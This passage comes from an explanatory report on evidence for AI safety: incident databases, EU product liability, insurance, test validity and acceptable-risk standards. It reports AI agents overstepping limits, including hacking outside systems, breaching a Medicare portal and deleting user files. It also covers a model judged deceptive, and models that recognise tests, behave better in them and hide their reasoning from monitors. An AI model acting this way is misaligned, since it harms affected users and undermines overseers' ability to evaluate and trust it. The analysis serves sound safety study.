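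The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI disclosed the incident too slowly and by an inadequate method. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but did not suit this kind of incident. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that can penalise companies for not "rapidly" reporting cybersecurity incidents, and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model.

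OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. The Act mainly governs models that companies put on the EU market, and an agent inside a laboratory may not count as one. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act would cover internal use, along with objections to them. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other companies, but lawyers disagree about whether it has the power to act (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

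### What a list of incidents can show

Nobody can turn OpenAI's 19 cases into a failure rate. The number of reports depends on how often people use a system, how often it causes harm, and how often somebody notices and reports the harm:

reports = N · p · q

where N is the number of uses, p the chance of harm in each use, and q the share of harms that reach the database. Suppose people use a chatbot a million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and a tenth of the harms get reported. That makes 10 reports. The next year use triples, the harm rate halves and reporting doubles, and there are 30. Someone who looked only at the reports would conclude that the chatbot had become three times as dangerous, when it had become twice as safe.

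Waymo's safety figures avoid this problem because the company publishes its mileage and has to report its crashes. Most databases of AI incidents lack both N and q. The OECD's monitor, for example, relies on news coverage. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) contains an AI-generated summary of complaints from several developers, but no figure for how many people used the model without losing anything.

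Comparing companies is even riskier. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects what the two companies had published by then more than whose agents behaved worse. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. If the public treated the longer list as proof of a worse product, companies would learn to publish less.

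A list of incidents can still show that a kind of failure is possible, which matters when a developer has claimed otherwise. One confirmed case of an agent deleting a customer's database is enough reason for other customers to check their backups.

### A claim against the maker of an insulin pump

Reports may prevent future injuries, but they don't compensate people who have already been injured. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes compensation easier for some injured people to get. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

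Suppose the patient whose insulin pump did not allow for exercise buys it in 2027, goes for a long run, and collapses. She breaks her wrist and her phone, misses two months of work, and sues the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer.

She has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused that damage. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Her injury, her lost wages and the damage to her own phone all count, but damage to a laptop she used only for work would not.

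Proving the defect is the difficult part, because the evidence is in the company's files. She first has to make her claim plausible, perhaps with a log showing that the pump kept delivering insulin while her blood sugar fell. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and the equations it used, while protecting its trade secrets.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Patients are entitled to expect a pump to work safely when they run, because running is foreseeable. The company's mathematical proof, which assumed that nobody exercised, does not cover running. A warning in the leaflet would not by itself make an unsafe pump safe.

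The court must presume that the pump was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered
- the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use

Suppose none of these applies, because the company hands over its files and the pump did exactly what its designers intended. The court must still presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, particularly because the technology is complicated. This is probably the most important rule for AI, since it lets her win without explaining how a neural network works. The company can try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a faulty batch of insulin caused the collapse.

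In most countries, the company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would fail here, because doctors have known for decades that exercise lowers blood sugar. It might work better for a surprising failure in a new kind of model, which is where people have most reason to worry.

She generally has three years to sue once she knows about the damage, the defect and whom to sue, and usually has to do so within ten years of the pump reaching the market. EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. If her country is late, she may have to sue under the older rules, because a person generally cannot rely on a directive alone against a private company.

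### Harms that the directive leaves out

The pump is a fairly easy case. Of the four invented cases used earlier to compare definitions of harm, only the pedestrian whom a braking system failed to detect in fog would have a similarly clear claim.

An office whose AI agent deleted client records gets nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes data they use for professional purposes. It is unclear whether the man who followed a chatbot's starvation diet could claim, because the directive covers software but not information. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a product liability claim under the old rules by a woman who had followed a newspaper's health tip, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's advice is more like that column or the output of a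 faulty machine.

Applicants rejected by a biased hiring model have no claim under the directive either, since discrimination is not a type of damage it covers. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that could have helped. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

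A job applicant rejected by an AI model can use equality law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination. To find those facts, she would need to know how the model ranked other applicants, and she may not know that a model ranked her. If the model wrongly rejects 10,000 people who would each have won €500 in compensation, the total harm is €5 million, but few of them would hire a lawyer over €500. Consumer groups can bring some claims on behalf of many people, but this helps only when somebody has noticed the pattern.

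### What insurers will cover

An insurer has money at stake, so its willingness to cover a system might give the public evidence that the maker's assurances cannot. In 2026 many insurers were cautious. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. An insurer that adopts them can refuse a claim over a chatbot's mistake under a business's ordinary liability policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for almost any use of AI, in several kinds of policy.

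Other firms sell the missing cover separately. Munich Re, a German company that also insures other insurers, has offered policies on the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla assesses how well a model works and can then pay for losses if the model's performance drops, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%. Because the price depends on a measured failure rate, the customer has a reason to measure it.

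The simplest premium is the expected loss plus a margin for costs and profit. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a €100,000 claim. The expected annual loss is then €1,000 per clinic. If the clinics use different software and their claims are independent, the insurer will pay about ten claims in a typical year and very rarely more than 20, so it can manage with a reserve of about €2 million.

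Now suppose that every clinic uses the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a bad update that hurts one patient at each clinic. The expected loss per clinic is still €1,000, but in a bad year the insurer owes €100 million. It must either hold far more capital and charge more to pay for it, or refuse the business. Insurers have little history to estimate that 1% from, and a new model can make that history irrelevant.

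The price of insurance is also poor evidence about harms that nobody can sue for. If job applicants rarely win claims against a biased hiring model, the model will be cheap to insure no matter how biased it is.

### When the company cannot pay

Liability deters a company only up to what it owns. Suppose a developer with €10 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a €1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is

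1/1,000 × €1 trillion = €1 billion a year

but the most the developer can lose is €10 billion, so its expected cost is

1/1,000 × €10 billion = €10 million a year

A developer that cared only about money would not spend €11 million a year to remove the danger, even though removing it would be worth up to €1 billion to everyone else. Ordinary insurance would not correct this. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower.

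When a nuclear accident causes more damage than the plant owner's insurance covers, others may have to help pay. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima plant liable without limit but required it to arrange cover of only ¥120 billion. Compensation after the 2011 accident has passed ¥10 trillion, and the company could pay only because the government lent it the money and other electricity companies contributed. The victims received payments, but the threat of liability had not led the company to build a high enough sea wall.

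Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy in 2024. Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters, so that a developer would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. He would also require insurance for dangerous systems. The extra damages are a clever way to charge for a disaster that nobody could pay for afterwards, but a judge would have to estimate how close the case came to disaster, with little more information than an insurer has. They also depend on somebody noticing a smaller accident and suing over it. The Medicare breach went unrecorded for weeks and injured no patient who could bring a case.

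## The case that some systems cannot yet justify confidence

Charging a developer extra after a near miss helps only if a near miss comes before the disaster. Some people therefore think developers of certain AI systems should wait, because no evidence they could offer today would justify public confidence. This view mainly concerns frontier models and the agents that companies build on them.

People can hold this view without believing that the systems are dangerous. Someone who hasn't measured the ice on a deep pond has no grounds for trusting it and should stay on the bank, even though the ice may be thick. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 1993, when they listed not deploying flight software among the honest options. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants companies to go beyond delaying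 releases and pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland thinks that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

### Normal accidents

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

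Perrow blamed the combination of complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a scheduling mistake rarely hurts anyone. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to know what can go wrong. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one can also fail or mislead people, as the light did.

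Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply normal accident theory to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They argue that AI components make a system harder for its operators to understand, so normal accidents become more likely as those components do more. Even a tool that explains an AI system's failures can add to the confusion if its explanations are wrong.

Three incidents in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) look a little like Perrow's accidents. Claude models got into real computer systems while testers were measuring their hacking skills. The testers had deliberately left off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet, and the models would do harmful things to complete a narrow task. Any two of these conditions alone would probably have been harmless. But the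 misconfiguration was an ordinary mistake that a careful engineer could have caught, so the incidents are only weak evidence that such accidents are inevitable.

Critics have said the same about Three Mile Island. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that a similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had also misread the situation. The operators at Three Mile Island never got that warning, just as the TWA crew in 1974 never got the one they needed.

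Other researchers studied organisations that should have had normal accidents but rarely did, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. According to Williams and Yampolskiy's summary, such organisations put safety first, train constantly and encourage everyone to watch for trouble. They set goals centrally but let people on the spot make decisions. On an American aircraft carrier, for example, even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

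Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering time. A good safety record makes people complacent, and they take shortcuts that work on ordinary days but fail in an emergency. An accident may then be inevitable in the long run, but this hardly matters if people will have stopped using the system by then. The main weakness of Perrow's theory as a reason to withhold AI is that it gives no accident rate, so nobody can use it to tell a system that will fail next month from one that will run safely for 500 years.

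High-reliability organisations show that people can run complicated technology safely, but AI companies do not yet resemble them much. An aircraft carrier's crew can practise for years with much the same equipment, while AI companies replace their models every few months. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose most of its 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Neither theory can settle whether a particular model is safe enough, and much of the argument is therefore about whether the model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.

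### A sepsis model in other people's hospitals

Medicine has some of the best evidence on this question, because hospitals can compare a maker's figures with what later happened to patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

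*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside checks of the first model gave results from 0.47 to 0.83, so at worst it did no better than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) found that Epic's models for other purposes also did worse, and less consistently, in outside checks than in the company's own figures. The sepsis model probably did poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can look accurate by repeating what the doctor already suspects.

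In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals could adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems after each had made that adjustment. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so this time those tests had predicted performance in use quite well. The old model scored only 0.65 to 0.84 in the same comparison.

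Even an accurate AUC leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could alert at 37. Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's threshold. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis, so staff would check roughly four to eight people for each real case. The figures also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, in which patients met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet.

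This history counts against the strongest version of the case for waiting, that tests cannot predict at all how a system will perform in use. Epic narrowed the gap between the sepsis model's performance in tests and in use by fixing known faults and using local data, and outsiders then checked the result. But the model turns a fixed set of medical records into a single number, so its history is weaker evidence about chatbots, which have to respond to anything a person might type.

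### Typing errors and voting rules

Small changes in wording or formatting can alter a language model's answers. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of test questions, such as spacing and punctuation. The accuracy of one fairly small model, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points. In 2025 Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT added typing errors, extra spaces or hesitant phrasing to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The four models they tested became about 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves instead of seeking care.

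All these models are now old, and current ones probably handle a stray space better. But a tester can try only a few of the ways a frightened patient might describe chest pain, and a model's performance on exam questions doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to the others.

Developers and testers may also disagree about which system the testers examined. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive.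 The non-profit said it had found similar results on the public website.

If the website results were comparable, the objection doesn't account for Claude's errors. But Anthropic was right that the interface matters, because voters use the whole product, including its search tools and safeguards. Good results from the developer interface would be as hard to apply to the website as bad ones.

### Models that recognise a test

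Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial. In 2025 Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and its successors are probably better.

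Recognising a test is harmless unless the model also behaves differently. Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised action in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see the problem in only 0.1% of their trials. The chance that they see nothing wrong in 300 trials is then

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

If an agent fails 1% of the time and never recognises a test, its chance of passing 300 tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance is higher if the agent recognises some tests and behaves better in them. The 3/n rule, which puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n tests without a failure, would then give testers false confidence, because it assumes that the tests resemble use.

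A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers found signs inside the model that it was treating some situations as tests, although it had not said so (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries, concluded that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities.

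Bad test results are still informative when an agent knows it is being tested. If it deceives its testers, they have learned something important. Recognizing a test mainly weakens the evidence from good results, which a developer needs to justify confidence.

### Eight coders and a manager

Companies increasingly run agents in teams but usually test a model alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared agent teams with single agents. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

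The researchers chose these goals so that no program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose between saving patients and saving money. In some trials a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders running on the same model. The researchers typically ran about 30 trials of each arrangement with each of five Claude models.

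Teams of agents usually chose less safely than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted the results on either task from the results on the other, or from tests of a single agent.

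To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, and so less likely to see that it was missing patients. When they noticed, they were less likely to fix the problem and might treat it as someone else's job. Across all five models, the catch rate was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, only 4 points of that difference remained. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

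Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one coder the authority to fix any part of the program. In the sepsis task, this made teams about as safe as single agents. In the news task, teams came close to single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams were still 8 points worse.

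The small effect of extra checks is consistent with Perrow's view. But the remedy that worked resembles a high-reliability organisation, with shared goals and someone on the spot who is free to act on them. The experiment therefore supports testing whole teams more than giving up on tests. It covered only Claude models, on tasks designed to force a conflict, so it cannot show how often teams cause harm in ordinary work. A single agent that does better than a team may still not be safe enough.

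### Looking inside the model

A model might behave well whenever it recognises a test, so researchers would like to examine how it reaches its decisions. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows what interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can add. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe another copy's internal activity in words. They trained a second copy to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the activity.

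The description may contain false statements even when the reconstruction is close. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful or readable explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In an automated exercise, agents with this tool were better than agents without it at investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

Such tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors who rely on written reasoning could learn less from newer models than from older ones.

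Interpretability researchers do not offer interpretability as sufficient grounds for confidence. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had also given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical work by December 2025.

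Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the field's methods can show that a model has the wrong goals, but that "failure to do so tells us little". Henry (2026) quotes this remark in *Whatever the Odds* and argues that interpretability tools are still worth building for the systems people use now. Both points are right. A clear scan for a tumour is reassuring only if the scanner usually finds tumours of that kind, and nobody yet knows how often interpretability tools miss a model's harmful tendencies.

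### Two companies hold back

In 2026 some developers decided that their own evidence was not good enough. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

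Scrapping Astra 6.1 was a good use of tests, because bad results deserve the most weight. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praises the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so the public waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new Astra model. GPT-6.2 Astra passed OpenAI's tests, which is weaker evidence than a failure would have been.

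Anthropic intervened earlier in development. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on accidents, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

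Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That is a sensible precaution against criminals, but better filters would not show that a model is unlikely to cause unintended harm.

Withholding a model from the public also does not protect people from harm it causes while the company uses or tests it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal version, and the Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents were being tested. Delaying training protects people more than delaying release, because a model cannot escape before it has been trained. But Lifland reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

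### What a small release can teach

The main argument against waiting is that some evidence comes only from use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations. A developer who tests 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing the problem. If the company then lets 10,000 people use the chatbot twice a day, about six of their 600,000 conversations in a month will contain dangerous advice. If it released the chatbot to everyone instead, and people had 10 million conversations a day, about 100 would contain dangerous advice every day.

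A staged release gives a company a chance to fix a problem while few people are at risk. It works only if somebody notices the system's bad answers, and early users may not resemble later ones. Some harms also appear only at scale, as when one faulty update reaches a thousand clinics on the same day.

Hospitals can learn from real patients at even less risk by running a model without showing its alerts to anyone. Wong and colleagues could compare the two sepsis models because each hospital kept running the old one silently after switching to the new one. This is harder with an agent because its actions change what happens next; if it is not allowed to send an email, for example, it never receives the reply.

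Waiting also causes harm. A regulator that insisted on 275 million driverless miles without a death before letting Waymo carry the public would still have been waiting at the end of June 2026, when the company's cars had covered 271 million. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over those miles than human drivers would have had. The case for allowing the cars on the road was strong because one robotaxi crash can hurt only a limited number of people, and because California could bar the cars from freeways once problems arose there.

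Frontier models could bring large benefits, in medicine for example. But nobody can put an upper limit on the harm they might cause, and a company cannot recall a model that has been stolen or published for anyone to download. Staged release relies on early mistakes being small and reversible, so it is a poor safeguard for a system whose first serious mistake could be a catastrophe.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a complete stop is "both infeasible and undesirable". In Amodei's view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and careful developers can make the risks very small, though never zero. Lifland replies that companies should pause while governments try hard to negotiate a slowdown, and should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race ahead, and then as slowly as they safely can.

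Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about the evidence. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI pursue the right goals. Both positions would be easier to judge if their supporters said in advance which results would change their minds. For example, Anthropic could publish the test failures that would make it stop, and supporters of a pause could say what a developer would have to demonstrate before resuming.

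## How much remaining risk is acceptable and who decides

Amodei and Lifland could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to build the next model. Suppose both put the model's chance of causing a catastrophe at one in 10,000. One might accept that risk for the sake of new medicines, while the other might refuse it because most of the people at risk had never agreed to it. More evidence would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

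### Yardsticks for acceptable risk

The strictest standard is no harm at all, which is the one in the 2019 guidelines' sentence about confidence. The best reason for it is that nobody should have to be injured so that other people can have a more convenient product. Britain already applies this standard to a few hazards. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the safety regulator HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, gives the example of 2-naphthylamine, a carcinogen that is very hard to contain. British law has banned its manufacture and use since 1967.

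For most products, zero harm works better as a goal than as a requirement for sale. The UK government's road safety strategy treats deaths and serious injuries as avoidable, but the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on self-driving cars, calls it "unrealistic" to expect no collisions.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set a slightly weaker standard, under which makers would have to reduce risks "as far as possible". Companies have an interest in deciding that the next safeguard is too expensive, and under this wording they could not use expense as a reason to leave it out. But engineers can nearly always add another safeguard, so it is hard to know when they have finished.

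Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) prefers the standard that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may leave out a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent, so a safeguard that costs twice the value of that harm may still be compulsory. This gives engineers a point at which they can stop adding safeguards, while still favouring safety.

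Others want a fixed numerical limit, such as aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion hours or the public threshold that Levy and Perl propose. A limit can protect each person no matter how much others gain from the system, and outsiders can see if somebody relaxes it. But the limit gives a company already below it no reason to improve.

British legislators and the United Nations' vehicle regulators compare self-driving cars with a competent human driver. People already accept the risk of sharing the road with such drivers, so a car that does no worse should not add to it. But it is hard to agree on which human driver to use as the standard, and a self-driving car might crash as often overall as that driver while hitting more cyclists.

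The last criterion is whether the benefits outweigh the harms. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) warns that fear or badly designed regulation could lead people to use AI too little and lose its benefits. This matters most when refusing a system would also lead to deaths. HSE objects that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person.

### The dispute over Article 9

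The EU's choice between these yardsticks depended on a few words in Article 9, the AI Act's risk management rule. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued during the negotiations that requiring makers to reduce risks "as far as possible" was unworkable, and that they should reduce them as far as was reasonable.

Their main evidence came from EU law on medical devices, which also requires manufacturers to reduce risk as far as possible, but only if doing so does not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For example, lowering the power of an electrical surgical instrument makes it safer, but if the power is too low, the instrument can't cut tissue. The Commission left this qualification out of its AI proposal.

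In 2010 the Commission had also objected to an international standard that let device manufacturers weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefit. The standards body then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer had done enough. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep considering costs but to "create a separate document for that purpose".

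Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a rule against considering cost encourages companies to hide their reasoning. To show that they have reduced risk as far as possible, device makers now follow the "state of the art", which seems to mean good industry practice. If AI companies do the same, the largest ones will in effect set the standard. In 2023 Google reportedly planned to "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept to avoid falling behind OpenAI.

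A standard of reasonableness, like the one courts use in negligence cases, would instead require a maker to consider openly how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution would cost, and how much less useful the precaution would make the product. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but few people would think it reasonable.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that a company judging its own costs will tend to find safeguards unreasonable. They argue that the law should therefore resolve doubts in favour of safety and involve regulators and affected people in the judgement. They suggest the standard "as low as reasonably practicable" as a compromise.

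The legislators mixed the proposals instead.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining risk must be | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Makers must reduce risk through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
| Makers weigh safeguards against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned, though makers may seek "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements |

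The Council introduced the limit to risks that a maker can "reasonably" reduce, which gives companies some room to argue that a safeguard is disproportionate. But the Act omits Parliament's "reasonably judged", and many very expensive safeguards are technically feasible. A company that rejects one because of its price still cannot be sure that it has complied, so it has a motive to keep the calculation in a separate document. The Act's preamble does advise makers to document and explain their choices and, where relevant, to involve outside experts and stakeholders.

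### HSE's limits and the careful driver

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year unacceptable for nearly all workers. For members of the public exposed to a risk for society's benefit, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as "broadly acceptable" and does not usually require further reductions. Between these levels, a company must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

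HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of chemical and fuel plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and after improvements ministers judged it just tolerable.

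HSE describes all these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely constrain industries, because most do much better. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work. Public concern can also lead to regulation even when the risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities. The public supported the change, although few people had died in such activities.

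The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The UN's vehicle regulators adopted a similar standard on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) and UN News (2026).

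Some people asked the Department for Transport to set a numerical safety standard for driverless cars, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined in its June consultation because Britain has too few driverless cars to produce enough data, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and officials would learn a car's collision rate only after approving it. The draft principles therefore describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. Dutch regulators have defined a careful and competent driver more concretely, as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

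Judging a car by its behaviour is practical, but the car could drive well for an examiner and still make rare, fatal mistakes that no person would make. The government must also report each year on how the cars perform on the road, and these reports may reveal such mistakes after people have been hurt.

### Whether frontier developers state a limit

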